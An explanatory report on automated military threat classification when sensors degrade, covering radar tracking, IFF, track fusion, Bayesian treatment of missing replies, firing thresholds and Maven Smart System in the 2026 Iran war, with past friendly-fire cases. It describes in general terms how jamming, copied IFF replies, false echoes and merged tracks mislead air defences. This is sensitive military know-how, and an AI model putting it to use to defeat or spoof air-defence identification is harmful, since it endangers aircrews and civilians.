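# Automated military threat classification with degraded sensors: failures, human oversight and operator performance

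## From sensor contact to firing decision

Automated threat classification uses software to sort the objects that military sensors detect into friendly, neutral, unknown and hostile. Air-defence crews depend on it because missiles and jets arrive faster than people can plot them by hand. At least 89 armed forces operate air-defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). Military staffs that select ground targets now use related software to analyse drone video and satellite images.

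All of this software relies on sensor data, which can degrade when radars break, hills or rain interfere, enemies jam receivers, or networks drop out. The label on the screen may look the same as it did when the sensors were working properly. The crew must then decide how much to trust it, knowing that they may discard their best evidence if they ignore the label, or shoot down an airliner or a friendly aircraft if they follow it.

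Two events in Kuwait in March 2026, during the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran, show how air defences can miss a threat or fire on friendly aircraft. On 1 March an Iranian drone hit a US command post at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. Radar had not detected it, according to the Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), and the port's loudspeaker had given the all-clear about 20 minutes before the strike. The same month, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack; all six crew members ejected safely. The incident shows that crews still mistake friendly aircraft for enemies, but the US military was still investigating the cause when CBN published *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026), so any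 contribution from software is not yet known.

### One aircraft through the chain

In a hypothetical case, a fighter is flying home towards a friendly warship at 250 metres a second during an enemy raid, and the ship's crew does not yet know whose aircraft it is.

The ship's radar sends out pulses, and its receiver compares the returning signal with the background noise. An echo that crosses a threshold becomes a contact. People choose the radar's mode and the sectors it covers, and on some sets they can lower the threshold, which brings in fainter objects but also more birds and wave tops. An object that no sensor detects never reaches the later steps, as happened at Port Shuaiba. The reported difficulties there came from the target. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen*, relaying the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, describes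 a jet-powered drone that was faster than the propeller-driven kind US troops in the region usually meet and that came down vertically, giving little clue to its direction of approach.

A single radar echo gives little more than a position. Tracking software links echoes from successive sweeps into a track, which records one object's position, speed, course and, eventually, its label. If a fighter passes close to another aircraft, the software can swap their tracks and attach one aircraft's label to the other. Operators watch for tracks that jump, split or freeze, and can correct them by hand.

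The ship also receives tracks from other ships, aircraft and ground radars over a data link such as Link 16, which units use to share tracks and their own positions. Fusion software tests whether the ship's track and another unit's track belong to the same aircraft. If it wrongly matches the tracks of two aircraft, one of them is hidden, and if it fails to match two tracks of the same aircraft, a nonexistent second aircraft appears on everyone's screen. When the software can't choose between two possible matches, an operator decides, often by talking to the other unit.

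The software then proposes a type for the track, such as "fighter", "airliner" or "missile", based on its speed, height, rate of climb, the shape of its echo and any radio emissions. An operator can accept the proposal, change it or leave the track as unknown.

The crew must still determine whose fighter it is, a step usually called identification. The system sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers. It also compares the aircraft's path with the zones in which the crew may engage. Bode and Watts explain that these zones are based on data about the flight paths of civilian and friendly military aircraft. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the orders that say when they may fire, and call the pilot on the radio if there is time. If the fighter is friendly but its transponder has failed, the crew sees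 a fast aircraft that is approaching during a raid and does not answer the IFF query. These observations are all correct, but they could lead the crew to conclude wrongly that the fighter is hostile.

When several tracks look threatening, the command software ranks them by parameters people set beforehand and pairs them with weapons. In operator-approval mode, the system fires only if a person agrees. In operator-veto mode, it fires unless a person stops it in time. If the radar first detects a fighter 40 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres per second, the whole process has 160 seconds to run before the aircraft is overhead, and less if the crew fears it will launch a missile from a distance. Even crews with good equipment have shot down friendly aircraft by mistake. Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg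 shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea in December 2024.

### Three kinds of tool

The software that supplies the labels comes in three families, which fail in different ways.

The oldest air-defence software is rule-based. Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard combat system, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, follow instructions written by engineers. A much simplified rule might read: if a track is inbound above a certain speed, lies outside every friendly corridor and returns no IFF reply, label it hostile. ARI, an American advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal engagements, points out in a 2026 paper that engineers can later trace why such software produced a given output. Bode and Watts argue that the parameters people set can still work in unpredictable and problematic ways. Both can be right, because a rule that runs exactly as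 written can still label a friendly aircraft hostile if its IFF reply never arrives.

ARI lists Aegis and Patriot among the fielded weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. In 2026, weapons of this kind are still used to defend ships and bases against aircraft and missiles, where there is often too little time for a slower response.

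A learned recogniser gets its rules from examples. Developers show a neural network a large collection of labelled images or radio signals, and training adjusts the network until its outputs match the labels. The finished network then assigns a label to a new image, usually with a score. Engineers cannot simply read the network's rules, because they did not write them. The larger worry is that the network can fail on unfamiliar input. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly on Russia or Germany because the landscape differs. It warns that such a model can be both wrong and confident. A cracked lens or a noisy receiver can also produce input unlike anything in the training set. According to ARI, the clearest available example of a recogniser in US service is the automated target recognition of Project Maven, which picks out objects of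 interest in drone footage for people to assess.

Decision-support systems are the layer above the sensors and recognisers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition in which these systems offer solutions that a human expert can accept or reject. According to the paper, most military examples are still in research and development, though Ukraine already uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to pool battlefield sensor data and recommend actions. The largest American example is the Maven Smart System.

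### Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to label drone imagery. Google, its early partner, left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. The name now covers several things, and *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes two that news reports tend to conflate. Maven's target recogniser finds objects in images. Maven Smart System is the platform where people see those findings alongside data from its many other feeds. At US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, the platform drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since.

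Computer vision draws a yellow box around a potential target in live drone or satellite video. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). A person checks the label. The user can then select the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike and watches its effects in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to another by hand. That was slow, but it gave several people a look at the data. Two pieces of software now separate the user from the camera, and how visible a camera fault is depends on both.

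Large language models were added later. Analysts can use them to ask questions in plain language and to search thousands of detections for patterns over time. The system has used Anthropic's Claude for this, but after a dispute with the company in 2026 over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon required its vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products.

Use of the Maven Smart System has grown fast. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered in March that it become a programme of record, which gives it a stable place in the budget (Reuters in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Marine Corps was widening its own access by October, after a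 larger licence took effect on the 1st (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026).

CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before the platform existed. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Kahn and her co-authors add, from press reporting, that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders took minutes.

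Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands the US forces using the system in the region, said in March that humans will always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot", according to a study of such systems by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Palantir, which sells the system, likewise says that humans select and approve the targets. Outsiders have been more guarded. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found it unclear exactly how the US military was using the system in Iran. ARI, which has a bill to promote, writes that targeting mistakes have occurred in the campaign and that analysts may lack the capacity to assess the software's recommendations.

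A rough calculation illustrates ARI's doubt. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's imagery agency, has claimed that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when a US Army corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people divided 1,000 recommendations an hour among themselves, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation. The two figures come from different settings, and nobody has said that any cell works at that pace. Every figure officials have given publicly for the Iran campaign measures speed or volume, and none gives an error rate, with either working or failing sensors.

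### How sensing degrades

Degraded sensing covers every condition in which data are missing, late, noisy, misaligned or false. The causes differ, and so do the traces they leave on a screen:

- Damage: fragments knock out part of a radar antenna, and the radar loses range.
- Equipment fault: a friendly aircraft's transponder dies, and its IFF reply stops.
- Obstruction: a ridge hides a low-flying drone until it is close.
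- Weather: heavy rain returns echoes of its own, in which a small aircraft disappears.
- Jamming: an enemy transmitter floods the radar's frequency with noise, so that the crew may learn the jammer's direction but not the range of anything behind it.
- False signals: a device records a radar pulse and sends it back late, which creates an aircraft where there is none.
- Delay: a track is ten seconds old when it reaches the screen, and a jet at 250 metres a second is already 2.5 kilometres from where the symbol sits.
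- Misalignment: two radars disagree by one degree about where north is, and at 100 kilometres they place the same aircraft about 1.7 kilometres apart.
- Lost network: a ship drops off Link 16 and stops receiving the positions that friendly aircraft report about themselves.

A crew can easily see noise covering half a radar screen. Delay, misalignment and convincing false signals give the crew much less reason to doubt the display, because it still looks complete, with clear symbols in the wrong places. A lost network connection can also go unnoticed if the display keeps showing old tracks instead of removing them.

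### Counting the errors

A crew can make two mistakes with a label. It can call a harmless contact hostile, which is a false alarm, or fail to call a hostile contact hostile, which is a miss. How often each occurs depends on the tool and on the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile.

A tool that classifies 90 per cent of hostile contacts and 90 per cent of harmless ones correctly can still be wrong half the time when it labels a contact hostile. If 10 of 100 contacts are hostile, it correctly labels 9 of them hostile but also mislabels 9 of the 90 harmless ones. If 50 were hostile, 45 of its 50 hostile labels would be correct. If only one were hostile, about one in twelve of its hostile labels would be correct.

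Two further quantities describe the observer, whether person or machine. Sensitivity is how well the observer tells hostile contacts from harmless ones, and the response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before classifying a contact as hostile. Psychologists usually measure sensitivity as d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of hostile contacts caught, F is the share of harmless contacts wrongly flagged, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The formula assumes that the evidence for hostile and for harmless contacts follows two bell curves of equal width. For the tool above, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28), or 2.56. A stricter criterion reduces false alarms but increases misses, without changing d′. Failing sensors lower d′. The table applies this to the same 100 contacts, in round numbers, with a fault that halves d′ to 1.28.

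| Sensors and criterion | Hostile caught (of 10) | Missed | False alarms (of 90) | Hostile labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, as above | 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Healthy, stricter criterion | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 of 7 |
| Degraded, crew keeps misses at 1 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 9 of 54 |
| Degraded, crew keeps false alarms at 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 of 14 |

With healthy sensors, a crew can choose a criterion that suits the situation, looser under a heavy raid and stricter near a civil air route. Once the fault has halved d′, every criterion gives worse results. The crew can still catch nine in ten hostile contacts, but only by treating half of all harmless traffic as hostile. If it keeps false alarms at their earlier rate, it will let half the attackers through. Changing the criterion cannot make up for what the sensors have lost, but new evidence can. A crew with 160 seconds left may therefore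 do better to leave the contact as unknown and use some of that time to radio the pilot or ask another ship what its radar shows.

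## Working out what a threat label is worth when data are missing

A threat label depends partly on missing information, such as an aircraft sending no IFF reply or no friendly unit reporting a position near it. Missing information counts against the aircraft only if it is rarely missing for friendly aircraft. A fault in a friendly aircraft's equipment, or in the system running the classification software, can make it missing most of the time. If the software still uses the rate from before the fault, it will label friendly aircraft hostile.

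### How gaps in the data become a hostile label

In 2003, a Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado, ZG710, that was returning to its base in Kuwait at the published speed and height. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified missiles as hostile based on their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF response. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad because they had to cover the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them, queried the track, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

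The RAF's Board of Inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. Ground crew had found the encrypted mode, Mode 4, working before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. Procedures existed for flying with a failed IFF, but a crew had to know about the failure to use them. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but the battery had no codes loaded for Mode 1, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Without those codes, the battery could not infer anything about whose aircraft it was from the lack of a valid Mode 1 reply. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although having them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole set.

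A rule that records only "reply" or "no reply" puts an enemy, a dead transponder, a missing code and a jammed receiver in the same category. Engineers can add a category for "no valid test", but using it requires something to detect that the test was invalid. Nothing in the Tornado's cockpit or at the battery detected this.

Late data can indirectly lead to the same result. Suppose a friendly fighter flying at 250 metres a second sends a Link 16 position report that reaches a ship 20 seconds late. The fighter is by then 5 kilometres further on. Fusion software compares the gap between two tracks with the error it expects, and might join them if the gap is within three standard deviations. If each track has a standard deviation of 300 metres, the gap between them has one of √(300² + 300²), or about 424 metres, so the limit is about 1.3 kilometres. The 5-kilometre gap exceeds this, so the software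 keeps the tracks separate. The screen then shows one aircraft twice, as a friendly symbol at its old position and an unidentified track at its current one. A rule that looks for a friendly report near the unidentified track will find none. Software can move a late report forward to the present if the report carries a correct time, but this works badly when the fighter has turned.

Misaligned radars have a similar effect. A one-degree error at 100 kilometres produces a 1.7-kilometre gap, which is four standard deviations in this example. Engineers could widen the limit to 2 kilometres, but the software might then treat two aircraft flying a kilometre apart as one.

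Misalignment can also directly create a false sign of hostility. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian SA-15, a short-range missile system, shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 just after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran blamed a direction error of 105 degrees, which it said arose when the unit moved 100 metres. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* found that such an error would probably have made the airliner appear to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq, when it was coming from the airport to the southeast. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq hours earlier and expected a counterattack. By Iran's account, the operator tried to report the target, but his message never reached the coordination centre. Hearing nothing back, he concluded that it was a threat. In Canada's timeline, he fired 43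 seconds after misidentifying the airliner.

The Government of Canada doubts parts of this account. Its team could not confirm that the operator made the call, noted that such systems do not usually need realignment after a short move, and thought the crew should have noticed an error that large. The error would not have affected the speed or climb shown on the radar, so the operator should still have had evidence that the aircraft was not an incoming cruise missile, unless his height display was too imprecise to show the climb. Four other airliners left the airport in the 45 minutes after the reported move. If the radar was on and they were within its range, it would have shown them in the wrong direction too. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before PS752 took off, which the Canadian team found hard to believe of a unit on high alert.

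### What an unanswered query is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of hostile after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if hostile) ÷ P(evidence if friendly)

The ratio of the two probabilities on the right is called the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

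In this invented example, 5 per cent of contacts are hostile and the rest are friendly, so the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 19 before any query. No hostile contact answers IFF. When the equipment is working, 98 per cent of friends answer and 2 per cent stay silent. The likelihood ratio of a silence is therefore 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50. Silence raises the odds to 50 to 19, a 72 per cent chance that the contact is hostile.

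Now a fault leaves only 40 per cent of friends answering. The other 60 per cent are silent, so the ratio falls to 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67. The odds become 1.67 to 19, a chance of 8 per cent.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 contacts are hostile and 950 are friendly. When the equipment works, 19 friendly contacts and all 50 hostile ones are silent, so 50 of 69 silent contacts are hostile. With the fault, 570 friendly contacts are silent, so only 50 of 620 silent contacts are hostile, although a silent contact looks the same to the crew in both cases.

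The calculation also shows why repairing the display or training operators to read it better would not be enough. Operators need to know how often friendly contacts are currently failing to answer, and a single contact's track does not contain that information.

Silence can be useful evidence when this rate is available. In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) treated "no reply" as one possible output of an IFF sensor. Ralston, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, described each source of identification by a table of how often it gives each output for friends and for hostile aircraft. His illustrative system had four sources: IFF, a visual observer, a recogniser that works without the target's cooperation, and a track network such as Link 16. In his invented table for IFF, 60 per cent of friends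 and 10 per cent of hostile aircraft produce a positive reply. Silence therefore comes from 90 per cent of hostile aircraft and 40 per cent of friends, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.25, far below the 50 in the healthy example above. A recogniser's confidence score cannot replace such a table, because it may be too high on degraded input.

### The same fault counted as two sources

Suppose the fault is present, but the software still calculates as if the equipment were healthy. Another ship queries the same aircraft, also gets no reply, and reports this over the data link. The software treats the two missing replies as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 50 twice. The odds become 2,500 to 19, and the screen shows a 99 per cent chance that the contact is hostile. If dead transponders explain the missing replies from friends, the true figure is still about 8 per cent, because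 a dead transponder will not answer the second query either. If both ships queried all 1,000 contacts in the example, the software would show 99 per cent for 620 of them, and 570 of those would be friends.

To calculate the probability correctly, the software needs the chance that a friend is silent the second time, given that it was silent the first time. If the cause is a dead transponder, that chance is 1 and so is the second likelihood ratio. If the cause is a brief fade in the signal, the second query is nearly independent of the first. Suppose that with healthy equipment half of friendly silences have a lasting cause and half a brief one. A friend that was silent once then has about a 50 per cent chance of being silent again. The second ratio is therefore about 2, and the probability rises from 72 to 84 per cent, well short of the software's 99 per cent.

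Double counting can occur without a second query. A ship sends its track to a neighbour, which combines it with its own track and sends back the result. The first ship then receives its own evidence as if it were new. Clark and Campbell warn in *Integrating Covariance Intersection into Bayesian multi-target tracking filters* that common information in networks with loops can make fused estimates overconfident. If software treats one radar report with a 100-metre position error as four independent reports, it will calculate an error of 100 ÷ √4, or 50 metres. The smaller error narrows the limit for joining tracks, so the software may treat the next accurate report as a new aircraft.

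Covariance intersection, the method that Clark and Campbell build on, combines estimates without assuming that they are independent. Given two copies of the 100-metre report, it leaves the error at 100 metres. *On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes a related approach, which takes a weighted geometric mean of the two estimates and so avoids counting their shared information twice. For the two ships above, each with an estimate of 72 per cent, the mean is also 72 per cent. This is safer when both estimates rest on the same silence. When the ships' evidence is independent, the method discards some of it, since two independent likelihood ratios of 50 would justify an estimate of 99 per cent.

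Ralston raises the same problem with identity. He sees no reason for a visual sighting to depend on whether the aircraft's transponder works, but information on a command network may already include an earlier sighting or electronic query. His calculation nevertheless assumes that all the sources are independent. When the system is set to catch half of the hostile aircraft, adding three more imperfect sources reduces the share of friendly aircraft wrongly declared hostile from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. He says this gain depends on the new sources not being correlated with the old ones, so a crew should not expect it from three more feeds of the same network data.

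Designers of identification systems have known about the problem for a long time. *A Target Classification Decision Aid* (2013) presents Horizon, a demonstration program for naval crews, which uses a special algorithm to combine dependent evidence. The 2009 edition of *STANAG 4162*, NATO's standard for combining identification data, had a chapter on dependencies between sources; a newer edition has since replaced it. In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a prototype they built on a draft of that standard. The prototype combines local and remote data and recommends an identity with an explanation.

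If a message contains only the word "hostile", the receiving ship's crew cannot tell whether the label is based on a sighting or on the same dead transponder. An operator who can talk to the other unit should ask what it observed, because "we saw its markings" is much stronger evidence than "it didn't answer us either".

Cutting the network would not solve the problem. The battery that shot down the Tornado had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Board thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

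### The firing threshold

The decision to fire depends on both the probability that the contact is hostile, here 72 per cent, and the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be that probability, C_false the harm from shooting down a harmless aircraft, and C_miss the harm from letting a hostile one through. This simple version counts no harm from correct decisions.

If the crew fires, it makes a mistake only when the contact is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it holds fire, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Firing is cheaper when

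(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and rearranging gives

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If shooting down a friend and missing an attacker are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. It rises to 90 per cent if shooting down a friend is nine times as bad, and falls to 10 per cent if missing an attacker is nine times as bad. An interceptor that sometimes misses does not change the threshold, provided it is as likely to hit a friend as an enemy, because misses reduce the expected harm and the expected benefit of firing by the same proportion. The interceptor's price raises the threshold slightly.

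If shooting down a friend were exactly as bad as missing an attacker, the crew in the example would fire at 72 per cent and hold fire at 8 per cent. Double counting gives 99 per cent, at which the crew would fire even if it used a very cautious threshold that treated shooting down a friend as 100 times as bad as missing an attacker (the unrounded odds are about 132 to 1).

Ralston used a finer version with five labels: hostile, unknown but assumed enemy, unknown, unknown but assumed friend, and friend. Usually only "hostile" leads directly to an attack. He ranked all 54 combinations of outputs from his four sources by likelihood ratio, which depends on the sensors, and then calculated where each label should begin, which depends only on the costs and the base rate. With 90 per cent of contacts friendly and his assumed costs, a contact needs a likelihood ratio above 81 to be declared hostile,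 equivalent to a probability above 90 per cent that it is hostile. His system then declares 13 per cent of hostile aircraft hostile and labels another 65 per cent "unknown but assumed enemy". It declares 0.06 per cent of friends hostile.

Ralston's tables can also show the effect of a lost network, though he did not work through this case. Suppose an aircraft gives no IFF reply, the visual observer and the recogniser both indicate hostile, and the network has no identity for it. In Ralston's table the network gives no identity for 75 per cent of hostile aircraft but only 25 per cent of friends, so "no identity" multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by three. The total ratio is 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 3, or about 203, and the system declares the aircraft hostile. But if the ship has dropped off the network, it will get no identity for any aircraft, friendly or hostile, and the factor of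 three should be one. The total is then about 68, below the limit of 81, and the aircraft should remain under "assumed enemy". A fault unrelated to the aircraft can therefore change its label from "assumed enemy" to "hostile", and the response from watching to firing.

### Waiting for another observation

A crew that has time can look for more evidence before choosing. With healthy equipment, the silent contact is 72 per cent likely to be hostile. If either mistake counts as a loss of 100 units, firing now has an expected loss of 28 units and holding fire has one of 72. The crew could instead call the pilot on the radio, firing only if there is no answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of friendly pilots would answer, that no hostile pilot would, and that the radio does not share the fault that silenced the transponder. The chance of killing a friendly pilot is then 28 per cent times 10 per cent,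 or about 3 per cent, so the radio call cuts the expected loss from 28 units to about 3.

A hostile contact may release its weapon during the delay. With these numbers, waiting is still better than firing if a hostile contact has less than about a one-in-three chance of doing so before the crew gets its answer.

The Ministry of Defence reported that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had delayed, because its flight path was changing. Waiting required no extra equipment. However, the crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the radar if they had waited too long. Knowing the outcome makes waiting look easier than it was. Even so, the threat symbol was based on the aircraft's flight profile, and the next part of its descent would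 test whether that profile fitted a missile.

Waiting does not help when the new observation cannot change the decision. With the fault present, the probability that the contact is hostile is 8 per cent. If wrongly firing and wrongly holding fire are equally bad, the crew would need evidence with a likelihood ratio above about 11 to justify firing. A vague report of "something fast" will not provide that. Querying a dead transponder again will not help either, nor will a radio call if the aircraft has lost all electrical power. The unanswered call would even do harm if the crew took it as independent confirmation that the contact is hostile.

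An organisation can also make the system abstain by capping its error rates. Ralston tested a rule under which at most 1 per cent of friendly aircraft could be declared hostile and at most 1 per cent of hostile aircraft could be declared friendly. His imperfect sensors could meet the rule, but they then left a large fraction of contacts undeclared, and somebody still has to decide about those contacts when time runs out.

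### Where the numbers come from

All these results depend on inputs that a crew in combat may not have, most obviously the base rate, which is the share of contacts that are hostile. The table changes only that share and keeps the invented IFF figures the same.

| Share of contacts that are hostile | Silent contact, healthy equipment | Silent contact, known fault | What the software reports if it ignores the fault and counts the silence twice |
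|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 2% | 96% |
| 5% | 72% | 8% | 99% |
| 20% | 93% | 29% | 99.8% |

Ralston expected intelligence staff to estimate the base rate before a battle. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies deployed 62 Patriot batteries, which shot down eight or possibly nine Iraqi missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, a Defense Science Board task force thought this was too many batteries and attributed the excess to flawed intelligence about Iraq's strength. The base rate also depends on which contacts are counted, and there is no single correct choice. The share of hostile contacts among everything in the sky over Kuwait differs from the share among fast, descending tracks that point at a battery, and both change when a raid begins. A range represents this uncertainty better than one number. If the crew would hold fire at both 1 per cent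 and 20 per cent, it does not need a more exact estimate.

Fault rates are even harder to estimate, because they can change within minutes. Ralston considered sensor performance the most critical input and probably the most difficult to obtain, since it varies with range, height and viewing angle. He suggested using an expert panel as a stopgap and listed variation over time as a subject for later research. A panel's earlier estimates would not reflect an interrogator failure that happened ten minutes ago. The investigation described in Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) found that failed equipment contributed to the USS Gettysburg shootdown.

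Even a small chance of a fault lowers the probability that a silent contact is hostile. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault from the worked example is present, friends are silent 4.9 per cent of the time (0.95 × 2 per cent + 0.05 × 60 per cent), and the probability that a silent contact is hostile drops from 72 to 52 per cent. With a 20 per cent chance of a fault, it drops to 28 per cent.

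The crew can test for some of these faults by querying an aircraft it already knows is friendly. Suppose the chance of a fault was 5 per cent before the test. If the friendly aircraft is silent too, the chance of a fault rises to 61 per cent, and the chance that the unknown contact is hostile falls from 52 to 12 per cent. If the friendly aircraft answers, the chance that the unknown contact is hostile rises to 62 per cent. The test works for a fault that affects every aircraft, such as a broken interrogator or widespread jamming, but it would not have revealed the Tornado's own failed transponder. To catch that kind of fault, the commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF challenge and response with a control authority after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

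An enemy can also cause the fault by jamming. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats* (2022) notes that an IFF jammer may make it impossible to identify a friend. If jamming silences every contact, the likelihood ratio of silence is 1, so silence doesn't help distinguish friendly contacts from hostile ones. But jamming may mean that a raid has started, so the base rate of hostile contacts should go up. If it rises from 5 to 20 per cent, every silent contact has a 20 per cent probability of being hostile.

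The enemy can also adapt to the crew's rule. If crews fire at silent aircraft, jamming makes them shoot their own side, but if they learn to ignore silence during jamming, an attacker can jam to get closer. A calculation based on last week's rates doesn't account for this, because the enemy chooses when the fault occurs. Planners can instead compare the worst result an enemy could force under each rule. This leads to more caution than using an average, and there is no neutral way to decide how much caution is enough.

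The formula also requires a judgement of how bad each kind of error would be. Ralston accepted that this would depend heavily on commanders, since it includes the payload of an attacking aircraft, the vulnerability of its likely targets and the political consequences of killing one's own side. The loss of an airliner with 176 people aboard and the loss of a radar that protects a city have no obvious common unit. It may be better to start with a proposed firing rule and calculate the ratio it implies, because a commander who cannot state an exact ratio may still recognise an absurd one. Firing at 72 per cent makes sense only if a mistaken shot is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a missed threat, while firing at 8 per cent makes sense only if a missed threat is more than 11 times as bad as a mistaken shot.

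Some rules do not weigh the harm of one kind of error against another. After the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, a former pilot said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that a silent transponder would not have justified an attack without some sign of hostile intent. It is unclear whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on. Requiring a sign of hostile intent protects friendly aircraft whose equipment has failed, even when nobody knows the failure rate, but it also gives more time to an attacker who shows no clear intent.

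### When missing data hide an attacker

The same gaps can make a hostile contact look friendly, or keep it off the screen altogether. Ralston gives an example of a verbal engagement rule: attack only if the visual observer or the recogniser indicates hostile, and neither IFF nor the network indicates friend. At night, with the recogniser out of service, neither of the first two sources can indicate hostile, so the rule would not allow an attack even on an incoming bomber. If a system shows "not hostile" in this situation, the operator cannot tell from the label whether there is evidence that the aircraft is harmless or only a lack of evidence that it is dangerous.

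Calculated thresholds can have the same result. When Ralston raised the share of friendly contacts from 90 to 99 per cent, as might happen after several days of a successful air campaign, his system never declared any contact hostile. Even if all four sources indicated a hostile contact, the total likelihood ratio would be 270 and the probability about 73 per cent, below the 90 per cent threshold set by the costs he used. He considered "never engage" appropriate under those assumptions. The system would still let through an attacker who arrived later in the campaign, and it could not detect a change in the base rate, so somebody would have to update it.

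Merged tracks can also hide attackers. If a hostile aircraft flies close to a friendly one and the software shows a single track, the friendly aircraft's IFF reply labels both as friendly. If the friendly aircraft then turns away, the label may stay with the attacker. A similar error can occur when the radar loses an aircraft and the software keeps projecting its track forward. If something else then produces an echo near the predicted position, the software may give it the lost aircraft's identity.

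During a fault, even a correct-looking IFF reply is weaker evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Suppose an enemy has copied the replies and 30 per cent of hostile aircraft now send one. With the earlier base rate of 5 per cent and healthy equipment, 1.6 per cent of the contacts that reply are hostile. If a fault leaves only 40 per cent of friendly aircraft replying, the figure rises to 3.8 per cent, because the same number of hostile replies is mixed with fewer friendly ones. Most contacts that reply are still friendly, but a crew that assumed no enemy could reply would put the risk at zero.

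An empty screen needs the same treatment as a silent transponder. Its value as evidence depends on how likely the radar was to detect an attacker if one was there. *Split Happens!* (2022) describes how to use information about where a sensor did not see an object, given the sensor's field of view. *Verfeinerte Sensormodelle für Tracking-Anwendungen (Advanced Sensor Models for Tracking Applications)* also draws conclusions from missing detections, using a model of the sensor's performance. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a drone is approaching. If the radar would detect 95 per cent of such drones, an empty screen reduces the chance to 0.6 per cent. If the radar would detect only 30 per cent of them, the chance is still 7 per cent. An all-clear may therefore be reasonable in the first case but reckless in the second.

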